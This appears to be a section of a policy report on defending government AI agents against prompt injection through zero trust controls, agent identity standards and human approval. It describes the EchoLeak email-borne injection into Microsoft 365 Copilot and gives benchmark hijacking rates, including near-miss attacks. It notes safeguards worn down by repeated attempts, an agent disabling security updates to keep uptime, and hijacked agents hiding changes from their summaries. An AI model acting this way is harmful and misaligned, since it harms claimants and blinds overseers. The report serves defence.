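When the attacker's goal was fixed, attacks on every model succeeded far less often than the 11% recorded in January 2025. Changing the goal raised the one-try success rate about fivefold for Claude Opus 5 and seventeenfold for GPT-5.6 Sol, much as CAISI's new attacks had raised it for an earlier model. A benefits agency should worry most about the near-miss attacks, because an agent that enters a slightly wrong income figure seems to be doing its job, whereas emailing the whole claims database to a stranger is visibly odd.

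Cheaper and older models can be much worse. *INFUSE* (2026), another October benchmark, reported that 19.6% of attacked runs were compromised on average, and 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Newer versions were not consistently safer. OpenAI's GPT-5 was hijacked in 26.3% of runs, compared with 12.6% for the later GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the smaller GPT-5 Nano. A good result for a company's flagship model therefore may not hold for the cheap model an agency uses to sort its post.

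### EchoLeak: a flaw in a product that agencies use

Researchers at Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, which they named EchoLeak. They reported it to Microsoft in January 2025 (Willison 2025). An outsider only had to send an employee an email, and the employee did not need to click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot could pick up the email along with internal documents, follow the instructions in the email and pass information to the outsider.

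In principle, the attack exposed anything Copilot could reach, including emails, OneDrive files, Teams chats and SharePoint documents, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. It got past Microsoft's existing filter for hidden instructions. The flaw received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

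Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw and said no customers were affected, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent*. Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers in May and published an advisory in June. SecurityWeek reported that customers did not need to take any action.

Because Copilot runs in Microsoft's cloud, one change protected every customer. But they had been exposed for about four months after Microsoft learned of the flaw, and they had to rely on its assurance that no one had exploited it. An agency would have struggled to check, because its own employees' Copilot would have read the data.

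Such leaks are possible when a system has access to private data, reads text that an attacker can influence, and can send information out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three conditions prevents this kind of theft. A caseworker's agent that reads letters, opens files and sends replies meets all three. An agent that can change a bank account can do serious harm even if it cannot send data out.

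### What a success rate means for an agency

The 81%, 8.5% and 2.0% figures measure different things, so they do not establish a steep decline. CAISI's 81% is the success rate of one very good attack. The competition's 8.5% is the success rate across all attempts, including clumsy ones, and it counts a working attack as a failure if the participant never submitted it for judging. Anthropic's 2.0% is the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. The AgentDojo results for fixed goals are the closest to a fair comparison over time, and they show real progress.

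Most of the tests also make attacks easier than they would be against a real agency. In the competition, participants could see the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks and warn against reading them as the frequency of real attacks. Someone writing to a benefits agency would not know which tools its agent has. Repeated attempts also increase the risk of discovery, particularly when each letter includes the attacker's own claim number.

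Other features of the tests could make their results too optimistic. Participants could not carry on a longer exchange with the agent, as a persistent correspondent could. They competed for a share of $40,000, while RAND's OC4 attackers have $10 million for an operation. The simulated offices also contain no government systems, where old databases with broad permissions might make the same hijacking either harder to carry out or much more damaging.

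If an agency's agent read one hostile letter a day, each as skilful as the attacks in the benchmarks, it would follow fewer than one a year at the 0.2% rate that Anthropic measured for a single attempt on Opus 5. It would follow about 11 a year at GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.1%, and about 50 at Sol's 13.7% for attacks close to the user's task. The figure of one letter a day is invented, and most real letters would be far less skilful. The calculation mainly shows that the choice of model and test can change the estimate more than fiftyfold.

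The damage from a successful attack depends on the agent's permissions, which no model benchmark measures. An agency can tolerate an occasional hijacking if the agent can only read one file and draft a reply, but not if it can pay people.

### Defences and what they cost

Developers' main defence is to train models to ignore instructions in the material they read. Meta trained its Meta-SecAlign model specifically for this, but near-miss attacks still worked 9.6% of the time. Companies therefore add separate safeguards around the model.

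Anthropic tests two defenses. Its "probes" inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. Its "auto mode" adds a second program that can block dangerous actions before they are carried out, so an attacker has to get past both. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, with the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded in brackets. Both models had extended reasoning switched on.

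| Setting | Safeguard | Tries per scenario | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 4.8 with safeguard | Opus 5 alone | Opus 5 with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Probes | 200 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 2.09% (15 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Operating a computer's screen | Probes | 200 | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 5.11% (8 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Using a web browser | Auto mode | 10 | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 0.08% (1 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

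The probes gave uneven protection and made little difference when Opus 4.8 was operating a screen. Blocking actions looks much more effective, although the attackers in the browser test had only 10 tries per scenario. Repeated attempts can get past safeguards. VentureBeat reported that in a graphical-interface test of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the attacker's chance of success rose from 17.8% on the first try to 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, it still reached 57.1%.

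Even a perfect score does not prove that an agent is secure, because attackers adapt. Dziemian and colleagues cite 2025 work by Nasr and others in which new attacks easily got past defences with a reported attack success rate of zero.

A safeguard can also reduce successful attacks to zero by blocking everything, so the useful work it prevents matters as much as the attacks it stops. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues from Google and ETH Zurich, measures this loss for a design called CaMeL. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan. A second model processes the untrusted material but cannot use any tools. Ordinary software then carries out the plan, tracks the source of each piece of data, and refuses any step that breaks the rules. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the system completed 77% of tasks with these protections in place, compared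 with 84% for an agent without the defence.

Even attacks that fail to hijack an agent can reduce the number of tasks it completes. In *INFUSE*, attackers hijacked Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 8.4% of runs, but the share of tasks it completed fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when the material contained attacks. An agency's agent might therefore resist hostile letters and still fail the people whose cases it was handling, which would be enough for an attacker who only wanted to slow the agency down.

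CaMeL's separation stops a letter from adding steps to the plan, but a letter can still supply a false income figure that the plan then records, so the separation only partly prevents near-miss attacks. An employee can catch these attacks only by comparing the proposed change with the original letter. The agent's summary is a poor substitute, because in most of the competition's winning attacks the agent's reply showed no sign of the attack.

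## Zero trust guidance and its extension to AI agents

No model in the public hijacking competition resisted every attack, so an agency also needs controls outside the model that limit the damage when an agent follows a hostile instruction. Most official advice on such controls starts from zero trust. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the US government, published its reference document on zero trust in 2020, before agencies had today's kind of AI agents. In 2026 NIST and the cyber security agencies of five countries began adapting it for these agents.

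### Who asks, what decides and what enforces

Older networks check people mainly at the edge. In *Zero Trust Architecture* (NIST SP 800-207), Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) pointed out that an intruder who gets past the edge can move around unhindered, as X2 did at OPM. They advise designers to assume that an attacker is already inside and to trust the organisation's own network no more than any other.

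Every request comes from a "subject". Rose and colleagues use the word for people, applications and other non-human entities, so an AI agent falls within their definition. When a caseworker's agent asks for a claimant's record, three components handle the request:

- The policy enforcement point sits in front of the database. It holds the request until it has a decision, and it can cut the connection later.
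- The policy engine makes the decision by applying the agency's rules to what it knows about the request.
- The policy administrator carries out the decision. It tells the enforcement point to open or close the connection, and can issue a credential that works only for that session.

Anything behind the enforcement point is implicitly trusted, because nothing checks it again. Rose and colleagues say this area should be as small as possible. If an agency checks the caseworker's request to the agent but lets the agent query the database freely, the trusted area includes the whole database.

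NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023), a draft guide to building these systems from commercial products, lists the information the engine uses to decide: the requester's identity and role, the health of the device, the sensitivity of the data, the user's location, and whether the behaviour fits the user's usual pattern. According to SecurityWeek, NIST lets agencies choose how to combine these signals. Some engines require a request to meet every condition, while others add up a score. An engine can also judge each request alone or take earlier requests into account.

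Earlier requests matter a great deal when judging a new request from an agent. Rose and colleagues give the example of a personnel clerk who normally opens 20 to 30 employee files a day, and an engine that raises an alert when the clerk passes 100. If 500 caseworkers each open 25 files a day through an agent with one shared account, the account's normal total is 12,500, and a thief who takes another 1,000 raises it by only 8%. If the agent instead passes each caseworker's identity to the database, 1,000 files stolen through one caseworker's account are 40 times that person's usual number.

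How often the policy engine makes access decisions also matters more with agents. NIST's definition of zero trust calls for a decision on each request, but one of its seven tenets is that access is granted per session. An agent might make thousands of requests in a session, compared with a few dozen for a person. Someone who takes over the agent after the session opens can use its access for the rest of the session.

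### The four stages of CISA's model

CISA's *Zero Trust Maturity Model* (2023) helps civilian agencies turn these principles into the plans that the May 2021 executive order required. It divides the work into five pillars: identity, devices, networks, applications and workloads, and data. Monitoring, automation and governance apply to all five. An agency moves through four stages in each pillar, and it can move faster in some pillars than in others. The last column of the table applies the stages to an AI agent.

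| Stage | CISA's description, in brief | What it could mean for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Staff configure access by hand, and apply least privilege only when they set it up | An administrator creates a permanent key, and nobody reviews it |
| Initial | Some automation, and some changes to access after setup | Software lists the agents' keys, and staff remove a few unnecessary rights |
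| Advanced | Central control of identities; access changes with assessed risk | The agency sees all its agents in one place, and cuts an agent's rights when someone finds a flaw in one of its tools |
| Optimal | Automated access, granted only when needed, with continuous monitoring | The agent receives a token for one claimant's file, which expires when the task ends |

RAND's SL3 requires at least the Advanced stage. CISA expects the transition to take years and to raise costs at first. Older systems, where many agencies keep citizens' records, are a particular obstacle because they tend to check access rarely and against fixed attributes. If an old claims database accepts only one account, the agency has to put an enforcement point in front of it and keep a separate record of which person made each request.

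### The 2022 order and progress since

OMB memorandum M-22-09, issued on 26 January 2022, gave civilian agencies until 30 September 2024, the end of fiscal year 2024, to meet a set of zero trust goals that follow CISA's five pillars. It required staff to use sign-in methods that resist phishing, such as smart cards and security keys. Agencies also had to keep a complete inventory of their devices, encrypt traffic inside their networks, and consider at least one fact about the device as well as the user's identity when granting access. Each agency had to make at least one internal system safe to use over the open internet.

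These sign-in rules apply to people, so, like the measures that followed the OPM breach, they do little to protect an agent's permanent key.

Evidence from after the deadline is too patchy to score each agency. DOGE staff gained access to the Treasury's payment bureau less than four months after the deadline. GAO later found gaps in the bureau's controls, and one was that nobody had compared the access granted with the access approved. Granting access by hand and not checking it afterwards is typical of CISA's Traditional stage, although the bureau may have been further along in other respects.

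In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post on agents and identity, NIST wrote that zero trust was increasingly common among organisations in general, but that just-in-time access, which grants rights only for as long as someone needs them, was not yet in use everywhere. Doug Cossa, a senior US intelligence official, said the US government had no unified system across agencies for establishing the identity of AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

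### The five countries' guidance on agents

CISA (2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* on 1 May 2026 with the Australian Signals Directorate and the other agencies that wrote it. The guidance sorts the risks of agentic AI into five groups.

| Risk group | What goes wrong | One of the agencies' examples |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its job needs | A calendar bot can read everyone's meetings, not only those of the person asking |
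| Design and configuration | The setup is unsafe from the start | The list of permitted commands is out of date |
| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in an unintended way | An agent with orders to maximise uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structure | Faults spread between connected agents and tools | Agents pass vague subtasks around until the system strains, then accept one another's invented results |
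| Accountability | Nobody can trace the cause of an action | Several agents handle a payment, and investigators cannot find which one made the error |

Zero trust mainly addresses excess access and unsafe configuration, but an agent that disables updates to avoid a restart may be acting within its permissions. The agencies acknowledge this kind of gap, noting that controls designed for people do not always work for autonomous agents.

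The guidance recommends giving each agent its own identity, backed by its own cryptographic keys. The operator keeps a register of approved agents, regularly compares it with the agents actually running, and refuses access to any not on it. This would expose an agent that a departed employee had left running.

The guidance on credentials resembles the Cyber Safety Review Board's advice after the State Department breach. Credentials should expire when the job ends, and an agent should obtain credentials for a privileged action only when it needs them. Before each such action, the agent should prove its identity again and prove that it is running the expected, unmodified code. An agent must not be able to change its own privileges. It can pass its authority to another agent only if the grant is approved, or if the grant has an expiry time and is recorded.

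The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval. The agencies' examples include resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. They suggest classifying actions by their potential harm, its probability and whether it can be undone. They would accept approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, but want a person's approval as well for high-stakes ones.

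The agencies make more than 100 recommendations and do not rank them. A small benefits office would have to decide for itself which to adopt first.

### Advice against sensitive uses, and agents on citizens' records

The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never giving them broad access to sensitive data. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping the task may be safer. The guidance is not binding and does not define "low-risk" or "non-sensitive".

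The IRS fraud pilot is hard to fit within that advice. The agencies' test requires a task to be both low-risk and non-sensitive, but the agent reads the taxpayer's reply, which is sensitive even if an employee makes the decision. Ukraine's Diia agent seems to fail both requirements because it issues official records and takes payments, although Ukraine did not help write the guidance. CISA did, and it advises US civilian agencies, including the IRS, on security.

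Elsewhere in the same document, the agencies recommend starting with low-risk tasks and extending an agent's freedom step by step. On that reading, the limit is a starting point, and a tax agency could let an agent reach sensitive records after enough testing. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) used similarly soft wording in July, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. It advised starting with lower-risk uses and requiring human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions, which implies that some agents will handle sensitive matters. It also noted that OpenAI had deliberately left its normal safeguards off for that test.

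The technology is immature, as the agencies say, but agents already have access to records. It is more useful for those agencies to ask which controls would keep a mistake small and reversible.

### The procurement agent, step by step

In the guidance's procurement scenario, an attacker gains control over contracts and payments through a minor tool. The table matches the agencies' recommended controls to each step of the attack, with an estimate of how well they would work.

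| Step | What happens | Recommended control | Would it interrupt the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | The organisation gives one agent broad rights over finance, email and contracts, and reviews them only once | The minimum permissions for each task, with separate agents for reading and acting | Yes, if the agent that uses the tool cannot approve payments |
| Trust spreads | Other agents rely on the procurement agent's output | Proof of identity for every call between agents | No, because the calls really do come from the procurement agent |
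| Compromise | An attacker takes over a low-risk tool | An approved list of tools and versions, checked regularly | Only if the check detects the tampering |
| Inheritance | Crafted requests lead the agent to use its own access for the attacker | Validation of what tools send back | Sometimes |
| Harm | The agent changes contracts and approves payments | Human approval, and a fresh check of permissions for each request | Approval, yes, if the approver sees the true details; the fresh check, only if the rules forbid the payment |
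| Concealment | The logs show a trusted agent doing its job | Logs that also record which tool supplied what information | No, but investigators would find the cause sooner |

The attacker can use the agent's access without stealing its key. The tool's response reaches the model as text, the model acts on it, and the agent makes the request under its own identity. The agent is registered, its code is unmodified, and it can supply fresh proof of identity whenever the finance system requires it, so strong identity checks alone would let the payment through.

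Narrow permissions interrupt the attack earliest. If the agent that connects to outside tools can only read contracts and draft a payment, an attacker who hijacks it can only do the same. Someone still has to approve the draft, and that person should see the supplier's name, the bank account and the contract price taken directly from the finance system, because a hijacked agent might leave the important change out of its summary, as agents often did in the hijacking competition.

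### NIST's questions about agent identity

The five countries advise giving each agent an identity, but don't specify how an agency should build one with the products it can buy. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper that NIST published on 5 February, proposed a laboratory project to demonstrate how to do so. Public comments were due by 2 April.

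Their questions show how much was unsettled:

- Should an agent have a permanent identity, or a new one for each task?
- How can an agency apply least privilege when it cannot fully predict what the agent will need to do?
- If an agent combines several files that a user may see separately, may the user see the combined answer?
- How can an agent prove that it is acting for a particular person, and how can the log link each action back to that person's permission?
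- After a prompt injection succeeds, what limits the damage?

The third question is particularly awkward for governments. An employee might be entitled to see a list of addresses and a list of benefit payments, but the two lists together reveal which households receive disability support. A database that checks each request separately would approve access to both lists.

Booth and colleagues considered several existing standards, which do different jobs.

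| Standard | What it does, in plain words | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management) | Creates, updates and removes accounts across many systems | It does not check identity or grant access |
| SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) | Gives each running program an identity that other programs can verify | It does not decide what the program may do |
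| OAuth | Issues tokens that let a program use a service with set permissions, without the user's password | A token can still be too broad, or work for anyone who copies it |
| NGAC (Next Generation Access Control) | Stores the rules about who may do what as a network of links between users, data and their attributes | It is only as good as the rules the agency writes |

In the benefits agency, SCIM would create the agent's accounts when the agency approves it and remove them everywhere when the agency retires it. Automatic removal should prevent mistakes like the one at Opexus, which closed one of two accounts by hand and missed the other. SPIFFE would let the database confirm that a request comes from the approved agent. OAuth would supply a token showing that the agent is acting for a particular caseworker, with access to one claimant. NGAC would hold the rule that caseworkers may open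 only the files assigned to them, and would update access when the claimant is reassigned to another caseworker.

The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, already uses OAuth to authorise access. The components therefore exist, but agencies have to make them work with each other and with older databases.

Booth and colleagues limited the project to agents inside an organisation and left outside agents from untrusted sources for later. The project would therefore not cover a citizen's own AI agent contacting a tax office, or the agents that probed government websites.

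### What followed the responses

The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference session on 10 November. In *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), SpruceID, a company that builds open-source digital identity software, described its experience designing systems that can be adapted for agents.

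NIST's AI testing centre, CAISI, had separately asked how to secure agents. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found that respondents broadly agreed that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but do not fully cover agents. The telecoms company Ericsson described agents as "new insiders". Many of the companies that replied to the two requests sell identity products, so it is unsurprising that they agree agents need identities.

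In its August post, NIST drew on the comments to describe mistakes organisations were making. People were giving agents their own passwords, which makes it impossible to tell who acted. Developers were using permanent keys, the quickest way to get an agent working, and leaving them in configuration files and logs. Some agents ran on employees' computers with all of those employees' rights.

NIST also warned that an agent that asks for approval too often trains people to click "allow", much as attackers wear users down with repeated login prompts. This warning partly conflicts with the five countries' advice, unless an agency reserves approval for the few actions that are hard to undo. NIST mentions another option, in which a person approves a plan in advance and the agent stays within it.

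Newer standards should close some of the gaps. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties a token to a secret that the rightful holder keeps, so a copied token is useless by itself. Transaction Tokens are meant to carry the original permission along a chain of agents and narrow it at each handover. Both standards do more to limit theft and excess access than to limit deception.

The NIST (2026) guidelines on protecting tokens became final on 15 September. Jadhav's (2026) *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* reports that they cover how agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and cancel tokens. Zero trust depends on doing this securely. Microsoft's email service accepted Storm-0558's forged tokens as valid, and a policy engine that relied on the same check would have accepted them too.

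*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October. The project page of NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now has a summary of the comments and an online collection of resources. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the page uses where the concept paper had "AI".) The centre is taking comments continuously and is still planning its laboratory demonstration, so agencies that deploy agents now do so without a complete working example from NIST.

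### A misled agent with valid permission

If a forged letter leads the benefits agent to change the bank account on file for a claimant, the policy engine approves the request because the agent's token covers that claimant and its job includes updating payment details.

Rose and colleagues foresaw part of this problem in 2020, warning that an attacker might induce a software agent to do something the attacker had no right to do, and that agents might face weaker identity checks than people. Better identity checks solve only the second problem. On the first, one commenter on NIST's post noted that permissions limit what an agent can access but not what it does with that access.

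The simplest defense is to limit the agent's permissions so that it can draft a change of bank account but not save it. Another is to give the policy engine a record of where the information came from, which Booth and colleagues listed among the project's areas of interest. A rule could then block any bank account number taken from an incoming letter until someone had confirmed it. The CaMeL design tracks the source of data in this way, though agents complete somewhat fewer tasks with it. The agency can also contact the claimant using the details it already holds, which works even if both the agent and the caseworker have been fooled.

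These measures suit changes to bank accounts better than changes to income. Claimants often report income changes by letter, and an agency cannot telephone to confirm each one. It may have to accept some errors, check a sample of changes against other records, and make sure it can restore the old values. Current models follow few hostile instructions in most tests, so the number of errors may be manageable, but near-miss attacks succeed more often.

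### An official with proper access

A policy engine applies the rules that an agency's leaders choose. When career officials at the Social Security Administration resisted DOGE's request for personal records, a new acting head granted it. A zero trust system would have enforced that decision like any other. Rose and colleagues accept that a dishonest employee with valid credentials and an approved device may still be able to reach whatever the job allows.

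Defenders of zero trust reply that it would still have helped. It could have limited each DOGE employee to particular records for a particular period and raised an alert at unusual volumes of access. Above all, it would have left a better record of what Employee A saw than the Treasury's payment bureau had. But even zero trust would have left a gap if staff had turned their screens towards a visitor.

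The people who run the policy engine are unusually powerful insiders because they can change its rules. Rose and colleagues therefore want the organisation to log and audit every change to its configuration. An agency can go further and send those logs to its inspector general. Judges, auditors and Congress decide whether the access is lawful, and they depend on records that the officials concerned cannot edit.

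### A file that has already left

Zero trust works by checking requests, so it cannot control model weights once a thief has copied them. The thief can run the model on their own computer, with no enforcement point in front of it. A stolen tax file can likewise be read without further checks.

Zero trust can do a good deal to prevent the theft of model weights. An agency can let caseworkers and agents send questions to the model without giving any of them permission to read the weight files. It can also encrypt the files and treat the decryption key as a separate resource with its own rules, so that a stolen disk is useless without the key. An administrator's request for a whole weight file would then stand out, because almost nobody needs one.

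The remaining weak point is the server that runs the model, because it has to hold the decrypted weights in memory. Confidential computing reduces this risk but does not yet stop someone who can tamper with the hardware. For an on-premises copy, the agency's own staff are best placed to do that, and they may also run the policy engine. RAND's limits on how much data can leave the machine would still slow them down, because the limits apply even to people with permission to open the file.
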